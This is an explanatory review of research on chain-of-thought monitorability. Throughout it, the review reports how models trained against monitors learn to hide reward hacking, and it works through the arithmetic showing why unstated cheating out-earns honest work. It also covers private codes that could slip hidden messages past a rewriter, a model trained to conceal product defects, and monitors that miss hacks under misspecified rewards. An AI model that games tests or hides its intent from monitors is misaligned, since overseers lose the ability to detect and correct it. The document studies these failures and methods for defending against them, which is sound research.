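Kirchner and colleagues thought the legibility tax might be avoidable. Their prover had to use the same text to find the answer and to convince the reader, so they suggested training one model to solve problems in whatever way worked best and a second to turn its reasoning into something people could check.

Kim and Lee built a small version of this. They trained a solver for correct answers only, froze it, and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a weak verifier. A sneaky translator, which was given the right answer so that it could avoid it, tried to make wrong answers convincing. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions got 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. Their own version of the original game reached only 22.3%.

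That comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the prover in their version of the original game wrote its solution without first producing a chain of thought, which may account for much of its poor result. They also ran no tests with people. Their evidence that the translations were more legible is their own impression that the text became shorter and better organised.

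Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) argue in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that developers should assess a reasoning model partly by how well weaker models can use what it writes, because safety monitoring and the training of smaller models increasingly depend on this.

### Readable text that did not produce the answer

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the solver's solution. This is a much weaker standard than faithfulness to the solver's reasoning. In the earlier question about leap years between 1890 and 1910, a solver could reach the right answer through two errors that cancel out. The translator could then write a correct derivation of that answer. The verifier would accept it and it would count as faithful, even though the solver never reasoned that way.

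This also explains why the tax disappeared. In the original game, the prover's only working was the readable solution, so keeping it simple limited what the prover could work out. In the newer version, readability reduces accuracy hardly at all, because the solver has already finished when the translator begins and the reward doesn't require the translation to follow the solver's reasoning.

A good translation is still useful if people only need to know whether an answer is right, and Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility in their sense ignores how the prover reasoned. But a translation offers little protection when the danger is in how the model got its answer. For example, an agent could break into a colleague's account to get a company's sales figures, then explain clearly and accurately what the figures show.

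DeepSeek's language reward is less prone to this problem because it applies to the text that the model uses as its working memory. On a hard enough task, the model still has to work through the calculation in English. The slight drop in coding performance is weak evidence that it did, since restricting the language of text the model didn't rely on would probably not have affected performance. Researchers can also check by inserting mistakes into the text and seeing whether the answer changes. This test wouldn't work on a translation, which is written after the model has reached its answer.

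Reasoning that serves as working memory can still leave things out. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with the language reward but usually did not mention the hints in Anthropic's experiments. The reward did not prevent these omissions, though it may not have caused them.

Models may also be getting better at writing whatever kind of reasoning a reader wants. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request. A more controllable model could more easily satisfy a readability reward with text written for the reader instead of for the task.

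Kirchner and colleagues preferred translation to direct training on the chain of thought, partly because they feared that any such training could encourage a model to hide its intentions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) similarly advises the industry to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", all else being equal.

How much a readability reward encourages a model to hide parts of its reasoning depends on what the reward measures. If the reward only counts English words, "Let's hack" scores the same as any other English phrase, so the model gains nothing by leaving it out. If a reader judges what the reasoning says as well as how readable it is, the model can raise its score by omitting whatever the reader dislikes.

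## What happens when a monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward?

When a monitor flags cheating in a chain of thought, the developer can investigate and repair the task that made the cheat possible. It is quicker to take reward away from every flagged attempt and let training remove the behaviour. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that penalising suspicious reasoning helped at first, but that under stronger optimisation models kept reward hacking without revealing their intent in the chain of thought. Researchers use the term obfuscation for this kind of harmless-looking reasoning that accompanies bad behaviour.

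The finding has influenced how developers train their models. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, OpenAI proposed training only against monitors that can't see the chain of thought. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that leading developers now avoid putting direct pressure on the style or content of the chain of thought.

### Why a penalty can favour unstated cheating

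In the leap-year task, a model can work out the rule or copy the five stored answers. Suppose copying always passes the tests, and the monitor reads only the chain of thought. It flags 95% of attempts in which the model openly reasons about copying, but only 5% of those in which the model copies without mentioning it. A flagged attempt gets a reward of 0 instead of 1.

| Attempt | Chance of passing the tests | Chance of avoiding a flag | Expected reward |
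|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the answers and says so | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Copies the answers without saying so | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Works out the rule | p | 1 | p |

If the monitor raises no false alarms, honest work yields the highest average reward only when it succeeds more than 95% of the time. A model that writes a correct leap-year function in 98 of 100 attempts gains nothing by cheating. The penalty removes the incentive to cheat openly, but on a harder problem, where honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, unstated cheating still yields more than twice the average reward of honest work.

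More generally, if the monitor catches a share m of unstated cheats and wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts, honest work earns the most when

p × (1 − f) > 1 − m

With m at 5%, a false alarm rate of 3% raises the required success rate from 95% to about 98%. If the false alarm rate is 5% or more, honest work can't earn more reward on average than unstated cheating, even if it always succeeds. Catching every open cheat instead of 95% of them doesn't change this comparison. Catching half of the unstated cheats would lower the required success rate to 50%, but a monitor that reads only the reasoning has the least evidence in those cases.

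The example assumes that the model can cheat without writing about it. That is reasonable here because copying five answers takes almost no reasoning, but METR's experiments with complex clues suggest that it is much less reasonable for a cheat that takes many steps to work out.

### Why light training can help before heavy training harms

Training can only reinforce what a model already does. If the model rarely cheats without revealing it in its chain of thought, the monitor's penalty at first mostly reduces the cheating that shows up there, and the model does honest work instead.

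Suppose the model starts by working honestly in 50% of its attempts, copying openly in 49% and copying without mention in 1%. Honest attempts succeed 60% of the time. In a simplified form of training, each round teaches the model to reproduce the mix of attempts that earned reward in the round before. The shares then change as follows:

| Rounds of training | Honest work | Open cheating | Unstated cheating |
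|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 2 | 94.6% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 0.0% | 16.6% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 0.0% | 66.4% |
| 15 | 4.8% | 0.0% | 95.2% |

After two rounds, cheating has fallen from half of all attempts to about 5%. A developer who stopped there would have a much better model. Honest work grows this much because it started out fifty times as common as unstated cheating. But an unstated cheat earns an average reward of 0.95, compared with 0.6 for an honest attempt, so the ratio of unstated cheating to honest work rises every round, and unstated cheating eventually becomes more common.

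The monitor would give the developer little warning. It flags about 47% of attempts at the start, 1% after two rounds and 5% after fifteen, when nearly every attempt is a cheat.

These numbers are invented, but *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which cheating followed a similar course. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on short Python problems. The model could see two tests for each problem and earned its task reward by passing them. The researchers kept a third test hidden to tell general solutions from code written only for the two visible tests. They first fine-tuned the model lightly on examples of cheating so that it would try both approaches. A monitor, also based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, read the problem and the chain of thought, and the model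 earned more reward if the monitor judged that it was not cheating.

The model cheated less for about 400 steps, then began to produce reasoning that misled the monitor and went back to cheating. Training ran for 1,500 steps, so a developer who checked only the first quarter would have thought the penalty worked.

Anwar and colleagues tried two other tasks. In one, the model answered hard mathematics questions, but the checker accepted the right answer or any negative number. In the other, the model translated mathematical statements into the proof language Lean and earned reward if the result compiled, even if it was trivial and unrelated to the original statement. In both tasks, the reasoning became misleading even without the monitor's penalty, and the penalty made it more misleading. The penalty slowed the growth of cheating but did not prevent it.

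Rating the text for legibility and coverage would have given a false impression of progress, because the reasoning looked more complete to a judge while it became less useful to the monitor. On the programming task, average coverage was 0.81 out of 4 after training on the tests alone and 1.67 when the monitor's penalty was added. On the mathematics task, the penalty raised coverage from 2.13 to 3.27. Legibility stayed close to 4 throughout.

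Google has reported a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while hacking-related words in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the chain of thought hidden from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although it comes from only two small runs.

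### How little pressure is enough?

Developers have sometimes graded chains of thought by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood Research, assesses one such case at OpenAI. An automated search of past training runs had revealed that some of OpenAI's grader models had access to the chain of thought when they scored an attempt. Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

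OpenAI concluded that the accident had probably done little damage. Showing graders the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on their scores. The models' monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant over the affected training. For one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and found no effect on monitorability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

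The remaining concern is that the accident may have suppressed rare but important remarks. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in training GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in one in a thousand of those attempts, and the grader marked down only those, that would be about 15 of every million training attempts. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not change. Redwood roughly estimates a 3% probability that the accident suppressed such remarks.

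Such a model would probably still reveal a plan to do damage if it had to reason about one. But the developer would have lost evidence of the model's goals, which could have prompted an investigation before the model acted on them. Light training also helps less here than in the leap-year example, where open cheating declines at first because honest work replaces it. A passing remark about a goal contributes nothing to the task, so the model can drop it without changing anything else, and even the mildest effective pressure removes evidence without improving behaviour.

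Nobody knows how much pressure this takes. A tiny fraction of a training run at a leading company may involve more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment. Redwood guesses that the run for GPT-5.4 Thinking might have processed ten trillion tokens. If the chain of thought changed the score in 1% of the attempts the grader handled, about 1.5 billion tokens would be affected.

OpenAI compared the accident with experiments in which it had deliberately put pressure on chains of thought. The experiments produced no substantial changes, though all but one exposed the model to more affected samples than any released model had seen. Redwood finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but points out that other properties may change at different speeds. It would like to see the experiments repeated with rare admissions of bad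 intent.

### When the two rewards conflict

Training on the chain of thought doesn't always lead to obfuscation. DeepSeek's language reward, for instance, gives a model no reason to hide a cheat. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to predict before training which rewards will do harm.

Kaufmann and colleagues divide the total reward into two parts. The output reward depends only on the final result, such as whether the code passes its tests, and pushes the model towards whatever computation produces a good result. The chain-of-thought reward depends only on what the model writes while it reasons, and pushes it towards certain text. Kaufmann and colleagues call the two rewards "in conflict" if no text can both earn a high chain-of-thought reward and accurately describe the computation that earns a high output reward.

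Penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating conflicts with rewarding it for passing tests that a cheat can pass. Cheating earns the most reward from the tests, but describing the cheat loses reward. To get the most from both, the model has to write reasoning that doesn't match what it does.

If the developer instead rewarded the model for reasoning entirely in capital letters, the model could still say in capitals that it was about to hack the tests. Kaufmann and colleagues call such rewards orthogonal and predict that they leave monitorability unchanged. They call rewards aligned if writing the favoured text also leads the model to compute better answers. Step-by-step grading can be aligned, because a model that writes sound derivations is more likely to reach correct results.

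The researchers tested these predictions on two tasks. In one, a model wrote code that might contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets someone in later, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, a model tracked a series of coin flips to work out the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. A length penalty was in conflict with the coin task because it forced the model to use abbreviations that no longer clearly showed what it was tracking. Monitorability collapsed under the in-conflict rewards and stayed high under the others.

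Conflicting rewards were also considerably harder for models to learn. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to a strong initial tendency to reason openly, which training has to overcome. This would help explain why models in some earlier experiments did not obfuscate even when they had a reason to. Such results call for caution, because longer or stronger training might have led to obfuscation.

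The classification is most useful when a developer understands the task well. A penalty on talk of cheating conflicts with the output reward when a cheat exists and earns more reward than honest work. In the leap-year example, the penalty creates no conflict for a model that succeeds honestly 98% of the time, but it does for one that succeeds honestly 40% of the time. A developer who knew of every exploit could remove them, but one who adds a monitor to catch unknown exploits can't tell in advance whether the penalty will be harmless. The same uncertainty affects step grading, which can conflict with the output reward if the tests have a loophole.

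### Rewarding text that predicts the output

A developer could avoid the conflict by rewarding the model whenever the monitor is right, whatever its verdict. Anwar and colleagues tried this as a comparison, giving the model +1 if the monitor correctly judged whether it had cheated and −1 if the monitor was wrong. A model that cheated and reasoned openly about it therefore lost nothing on this part of the reward. But this requires knowing whether the model cheated on each attempt, and a developer who knew that could penalise the cheating directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also cites earlier work in which rewarding a monitor's accuracy brought only limited and inconsistent gains.

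Anwar and colleagues therefore propose a reward that needs neither a monitor nor labels. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They write the quantity as

I(O; Z | X)

where X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought and O is the output. It measures how much better one could predict the output after reading the chain of thought than from the prompt alone. If the chain of thought says nothing that helps to predict the output, the value is zero.

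To calculate a reward for a single attempt, the researchers use the group of attempts that reinforcement learning already produces for each prompt. The reward for attempt i is

rᵢ = [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log average of p(oᵢ | x, zₖ)] / length of oᵢ

where x is the prompt, zᵢ and oᵢ are the attempt's own chain of thought and output, and the average runs over the chains of thought zₖ of every attempt in the group. The model itself supplies the probabilities p. In words, the reward measures how much likelier an output is after its own chain of thought than after a typical chain of thought for the same prompt. Dividing by the length keeps the model from earning more just by writing longer outputs.

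Suppose a model makes four attempts at the leap-year function. In one of them it stores the five answers, and its chain of thought says it will. The model gives the stored-answer function a probability of 0.8 after that chain of thought, but only 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the chain of thought had discussed century years like the other three, the probability might have been 0.3 after all four, and the reward would have been log(0.3 / 0.3), which is zero.

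This reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning looks suspicious, so the model has no monitor to evade and gains nothing by leaving out a plan to cheat. In the example, the model loses the whole 0.98 if it leaves the plan out. The reward also doesn't penalise the cheat itself, so an openly planned cheat can score as well as openly planned honest work.

In their first experiments, Anwar and colleagues added this reward to the task reward and the monitor's penalty, using groups of 16 attempts. The model stopped cheating on the programming task during training and never adopted the trick with negative numbers on the mathematics task. On the Lean task, it cheated substantially less but did not stop. The monitor's accuracy stayed high on the first two tasks, close to its accuracy with the reward that used true labels. These results are encouraging because the monitor's penalty was still in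 place. With the added reward, a model that hid a cheat in its reasoning to avoid the penalty would lose reward for being informative.

A model might repeat its answer throughout its reasoning to earn the reward. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions for 500 steps, in some cases with a prompt that described what the evaluator rewarded. When the prompt described an evaluator that favoured predictable answers, 55% of the chains of thought contained at least two copies of the answer, compared with 4% under an ordinary prompt. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of them. The researchers argue that repetition adds little reward when the same answer is also predictable from the other attempts. They saw no meaningful difference in average mutual information, although their estimate was about a quarter higher with this prompt than with the ordinary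 one.

### Keeping the meaning of the text fixed

Because the model supplies the probabilities, it can also earn the reward by reasoning in a private code. For example, it could learn to write about century years whenever it was about to store the answers, and a monitor that read those words literally would be wrong every time.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* addresses this by limiting how far training can change what the model does after a given text. The limit compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before the training began. For any prompt and chain of thought, the two should give similar probabilities to each possible output. The researchers measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence, which for each prompt and text is

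D = Σ (new probability − old probability)² / old probability

summed over the possible outputs. Training maximises the mutual-information reward while keeping the average of D within a budget, ε.

Suppose the original model, after a text about century years, writes the proper rule 90% of the time and stores the answers 10% of the time. If training changed this to 80% and 20%, D would be about 0.11. An even split would raise D to about 1.78, well over the budgets of 0.4 to 1 that the researchers used in their main recovery tests. Small changes therefore add little to D, but giving familiar words a new meaning adds a lot.

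The limit applies to what follows a given text, so the model can still write different texts. A model that used to cheat while writing about century years can therefore improve in two ways. It can keep cheating but start writing that it is doing so, which the researchers call revelation. Or it can switch to another combination of reasoning and behaviour that it could already produce, such as working out the rule and then implementing it, which they call replacement. The reward favours neither, so training settles on whichever is easier to reach from the original model.

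The method also guards against a good average that hides some very uninformative reasoning. Within each group, the most informative quarter of the chains of thought earn no extra reward for being more informative than the rest, so training concentrates on improving the other three quarters.

### Repairing a model that had learned to hide its cheating

The researchers tested the method on a model that had already undergone the harmful kind of training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the Python task with a monitor's penalty until it cheated often and its reasoning rarely revealed the cheating. Then they removed both the monitor's penalty and the reward for passing tests, and trained only on mutual information with the limit in place. They measured the results with a fixed monitor that read only the chain of thought and did not affect training. As a control, they trained the same starting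 model only to write longer chains of thought.

| Model | Cheats | Correct solutions | Cheats the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Mutual information with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Longer reasoning only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Mutual information without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

The monitor's recall, the share of cheats it caught, rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer chains of thought explain little of the rise in recall. The control model's were almost as long, at 233 tokens compared with 237, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheats.

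The monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the cheats that remained. Most of the benefit came from the model cheating less often. Out of 100 attempts, about 85 were undetected cheats before the repair and about 17 afterwards. If the model had kept cheating at its old rate, the improved recall alone would have left about 54.

The reduction in cheating is surprising because the reward doesn't penalise it. To find the cause, the researchers combined chains of thought from one version of the model with code written by the other. The improvement came mainly from the new chains of thought, after which the old model would also have written correct code. So the model had mostly replaced its cheating with honest solutions it could already produce. The same shift may not happen on problems that the starting model can't solve honestly.

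Without the limit, the model cheated even less and the monitor caught more of the remaining cheats. This version scored about 0.44 on g-mean², which is recall multiplied by the share of innocent attempts that the monitor clears, compared with 0.36 with the limit. But it solved fewer than half as many problems correctly, and the monitor flagged a fifth of its innocent attempts. A developer with many attempts to review would probably prefer the version with the limit.

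The researchers also repaired a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned from invented documents to hide product defects from customers. The model's explicit denials of a defect fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. When a brevity reward had made a model's reasoning less detailed, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. Simply rewarding longer reasoning was competitive with the method in that case.

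The method can also help models that nobody has deliberately damaged. After this training, a monitor could better predict from the chain of thought of a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 whether the model would answer a harmful request safely. On HarmBench, one of three collections of such requests, the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. The chains of thought became slightly shorter. The monitor's accuracy improved partly because the model less often planned to comply with a request and then did not follow that plan in its answer.

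### Information about the output is not enough

Mutual information covers everything in the output, including details that don't matter for safety. Anwar and colleagues show this by dividing it into two parts. If Y is the fact that the monitor wants to know, such as whether the model cheated, then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first term on the right measures how much information the chain of thought gives about cheating, and the second measures how much it gives about the rest of the output. If the first term is zero, reading the chain of thought doesn't help even a perfect monitor. Training increases the total, so it could in principle produce reasoning that gives more information about variable names and formatting but still gives none about cheating. In the experiments, monitors were generally more accurate when mutual information was higher, though the connection was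 weak on the Lean task.

The division also assumes that Y is visible in the output. This holds for stored answers, which are visible in the code, but an answer often doesn't show why the model chose it. In Anthropic's experiment, the model's long argument for the hinted answer, fish, made that answer easy to predict, so the reasoning could earn a high mutual-information reward without mentioning the hint. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation made up after the fact can be informative in this sense. They also doubt that their analysis applies when a monitor needs information about the model itself, such as whether it realises it is being tested.

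For the same reason, the reward does little to keep a model's methods human-like. A strategy that no programmer would think of earns as much as an ordinary one if the chain of thought makes the resulting code predictable. The limit keeps the text close to the meaning it had for the original model, which is close to ordinary English if that model learned mainly from people. That helps people understand a strange strategy, but it doesn't stop the model from using it.

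The evidence comes from small experiments. The model that had learned to hide its cheating has about 7 billion parameters, and it wrote short Python functions for which a held-back test could reveal a cheat. The largest model in these studies has about 120 billion parameters and was trained this way for only a few hundred steps. Agents that take many actions would be harder to train with this method, because it has to score each output against the reasoning from other attempts, which takes more compute as the series of actions gets longer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open how well the gains would survive further training. If a developer repaired a model and then resumed outcome-based training, the model would again be rewarded for cheating, as it was not during the repair.

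## Is it enough to leave the chain of thought out of the reward?

The simplest way to avoid teaching a model to hide its cheating is to keep its chain of thought away from everything that affects the reward. People can still have a monitor read the chain of thought and use its verdicts to repair the task, but not to train the model. In the leap-year task, an attempt that copies the five stored answers then earns 1 whether or not the model mentions the copying, so the model gains nothing by leaving it out.

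Final answers are under much more pressure than the chain of thought because people and reward models grade them, so a model learns to make them look correct, polite and harmless. If nobody grades the chain of thought, the model can still write there what it has learned to keep out of its answers. Some evidence suggests that leaving the reasoning ungraded works. In Google's comparison run, mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant when the graders couldn't see the reasoning. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's models seem quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave, and praises the company for apparently keeping optimisation pressure off their reasoning. In a March 2026 article on controllability, Korbak, Carroll and Baker describe OpenAI's "ongoing commitment to not applying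 optimization pressure directly to the CoTs" of its leading reasoning models.

Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward does nothing to keep a model's methods human-like, because the outcome reward still favours whatever works. It only protects the text in which people might notice a strange method, and only from the pressure to hide things that grading the text would create. *Monitorability Is Trainable* explains the gap by comparing monitoring to reusing something learned for one task on another. Training shapes the chain of thought to help produce a high-scoring output, while a monitor uses the same text to predict some property of that output, such as whether it is a cheat. The policy gives the model no reason to write down what the monitor needs, so the text will contain that information only if it also helped the model produce the output.

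### How grading outputs changes the reasoning

Pressure on outputs can also affect the reasoning indirectly, as Drori, Marks and colleagues argued in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes two ways this can happen, which Marks and colleagues had named in an earlier note.

Conditional spillover happens because a model writes its output after its reasoning and tends to keep the two consistent. Suppose the model sends the user a short note with its leap-year function, and a grader that sees only the note withholds the reward if the note mentions stored answers. The model mentions copying in the note 60% of the time when it has reasoned openly about it, but only 10% of the time when it has copied without reasoning about it. If copying always passes the tests, the average reward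 is 0.4 with open reasoning about copying and 0.9 without it. Outcome-based training reinforces the whole text of a successful attempt, so it favours reasoning that leaves out the copying, even though the grader never sees the reasoning.

Parametric spillover happens because the same parameters produce both the chain of thought and the output. A model that learns not to mention copying in its notes may learn not to mention it anywhere. Schulz reports that penalising talk of cheating in the output can suppress it in the chain of thought while the model continues to cheat.

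Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that something like this has affected Anthropic's models. Greenblatt guesses that they put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, largely because they don't distinguish sharply between thinking and answering, and sometimes think in the answer. Training on the answer then also affects the thinking. Greenblatt expects such pressure mostly to make a model less inclined to think out loud, not to reduce its need to do so on hard tasks.

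A developer can prevent conditional spillover by training each part of the text on its own reward. In the example, the developer would train the reasoning only on the test results, so open and silent copying would both earn a reward of 1. The grader's penalty would apply only to the note. *Monitorability Is Trainable* similarly separates its two training pressures, with one acting only on the chain of thought and the other only on the output. But separate rewards don't prevent parametric spillover, because a penalty on the note still changes parameters that the model uses for reasoning.

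Using separate models for reasoning and answering prevents spillover through shared parameters. In a design that Schulz credits to Daniel Kokotajlo, one model, the "mind", reads the question and writes a chain of thought. Another, the "mask", reads the question and the reasoning and writes the answer. Training the mask to sound harmless doesn't change the mind's parameters. Conditional spillover can still occur if the mind's reward includes the penalty on the answer, so a developer would also want to keep that penalty out of the mind's reward.

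The full design puts a third model between the mind and the mask, which rewrites the reasoning in different words and takes no part in the training. If the mind used a private code, the rewriting would probably destroy it, and the mask would then do worse at the task. The easiest way for the mind to get a message through is to use human language. Hidden messages can still get through, however. Schulz cites experiments in which two models, given enough optimisation pressure, learned to pass them through a rewriter.

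Training several models takes more computing power, and any model that developers leave untrained can't improve. Schulz says that few of the many proposals for keeping reasoning readable have been tested empirically, although Marks and colleagues have tried part of this one. The design also depends on the mask needing the mind's help to misbehave. If the mask has access to the leap-year tests, it can copy the five answers itself, and the mind's reasoning will contain nothing about the copying.

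### Rewards that contradict the instructions

Reasoning can fail a monitor even if no grader penalises any mention of cheating. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models on rewards that differed from what the prompt asked for. For each of three tasks they wrote a true reward, which matched the prompt, and a misspecified one, which favoured something else:

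- In the length task, the model had to answer a request within a word limit, such as 1,351 words. The misspecified reward paid only for answers that exceeded the limit.
- In the judging task, the model divided a preference score between two answers that people had rated equally, one labelled as Gemini's and the other as Claude's. The true reward was highest for an even split, and the misspecified reward was highest for giving Gemini 0.9 and Claude 0.1.
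- In the coding task, the model wrote a program that faced ten tests. The true reward required it to pass them all, while the misspecified reward required it to pass at least one and fail at least one.

Under the misspecified coding reward, a leap-year function that accepts every year divisible by 4 would receive a reward, because it fails the test for 1900 and passes the others. A correct function would receive no reward.

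Yan and Hewitt trained two copies each of three open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. They trained one copy on the true reward, as a control, and the other on the misspecified reward. Both copies saw the same prompts, and both rewards depended only on the output. The copies trained on the misspecified reward hacked it in 87% of attempts on average, while the controls' outputs met the same definition of a hack in 5%. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the instructions and the chain of thought but flagged only 18% of the hacks.

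In most cases, the models reasoned about the prompt and then did what earned more reward. On the length task, some reasoned about how to stay within the word limit and then wrote three times as many words as it allowed. In some of the coding runs, the chain of thought shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Replacing the GPT-4.1 mini monitor with the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna helped only a little, and it made no real difference on the judging task, where the models rarely mentioned in their reasoning which company's model had written an answer.

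The problem didn't depend on an outright contradiction between prompt and reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, monitorability fell further for two of the models, but it rose for GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning listed so many topics to cover that the monitor could predict a long answer.

In another experiment, the original, untrained models answered using chains of thought from the models trained to exceed the length limit, and they exceeded it in 85% to 93% of their answers. The reasoning therefore led to overlong answers, probably through its long lists of topics, although nothing in it indicated that length was the aim. A chain of thought can help cause a behaviour without revealing it to a monitor.

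These rewards are harsher than most faulty rewards in practice. A faulty set of tests usually accepts honest code as well as the cheat, whereas this coding reward gave correct code no credit. The hacks also took little reasoning, and METR's experiments suggest that a complicated hack would have left more evidence in the chain of thought. On the length task, a word count would have caught every hack. Even so, the experiment exposes a weakness in the case for leaving reasoning ungraded, because a monitor missed most of the hacks even though nothing rewarded the models for concealing them.

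### Getting the model to describe its reward

Since the models mostly discussed what was in the prompt, Yan and Hewitt tried putting a description of the reward there. They assumed that the developer doesn't know what is wrong with the reward, so the description has to come from the training run itself. Their method, reward description training, has four steps:

1. During ordinary training, save the model's attempts at 50 held-out prompts every ten steps, together with their rewards.
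2. Show another language model the attempts at the five prompts where rewards varied most, and ask it for eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. Add each description to the original model's prompts, and keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. Start the training again from the original model, with the description in the prompt for half of the attempts.

In the last step, the model generates an attempt with the description in view, but the training treats the attempt as a response to the prompt without it. If x is the prompt, d the description, z the chain of thought and o the output, the model draws z and o from p(z, o | x, d), and the training then increases

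reward × log p(z, o | x)

The model thus learns to mention the description without being given it. Half of the attempts are run without the description because the model almost always mentions it when it is supplied. If good and bad attempts all mentioned it, training would not favour mentioning it.

The descriptions were often accurate. According to one for the judging task, the reward favoured Gemini's answer "regardless of response quality". After the new training, the models' reasoning included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution", and the monitor caught 85% of hacks, up from 18%.

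Yan and Hewitt measured monitorability with two versions of g-mean². The hacking score asks whether the monitor flags attempts that hack the reward and clears the rest. The reward score asks whether it can tell from an attempt which reward the model trained on. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

| Task | Hack rate, before and after | Hacking score, before and after | Reward score, before and after |
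|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% → 78% | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
| Judging | 98% → 100% | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 62% → 60% | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |
| Average | 87% → 79% | 0.13 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.59 |

The average gain was 24 points on the hacking score and 42 on the reward score. The two scores differ most on the coding task, where a program that failed all ten tests didn't count as a hack. If the model's chain of thought included a plan to write faulty code, and the code was so faulty that it failed every test, flagging the attempt counted against the monitor on the hacking score.

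GPT-OSS-120B showed no gain on the length task, where its hack rate fell to 45%. On the judging task, the monitor raised more false alarms about the control models, which had learned to write that they should aim for a tie whatever the quality of the answers. People had rated the two answers in every pair equally, so the true reward always favoured a tie, and the false alarms were understandable.

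The method reveals reward hacking but does little to reduce it, and it requires a second training run. A developer with an accurate description of a faulty reward would usually do better to correct the reward, so the first three steps are useful on their own as a diagnosis. The fourth step makes more sense when the fault is hard to correct. It also trains the model to aim deliberately at whatever earns reward, even if that means writing a bug, which few human programmers would do on purpose when asked for working code.

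### When ordinary training makes reasoning easier to monitor

Training on outcomes can also improve monitorability, even though the reward doesn't target it. Some researchers have called this a "free gift". *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) examined when it happens. The researchers trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on different kinds of problem for 800 steps. They rewarded only correct answers and formatting, and tested monitorability mainly with hints in the prompt.

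The table below gives the average gains in g-mean² on some of the tests. The early gain is the largest improvement in the first 300 steps, and the later gain is any improvement beyond that peak.

| Training problems | Early gain | Later gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
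| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Taking the best result from several checkpoints somewhat overstates the early gains, but the pattern is consistent with OpenAI's larger runs, where monitorability rose at first and then changed little. The gains also depended on the training data. Training Qwen3-4B on science made its reasoning slightly harder to monitor on science questions and much harder to monitor on code.

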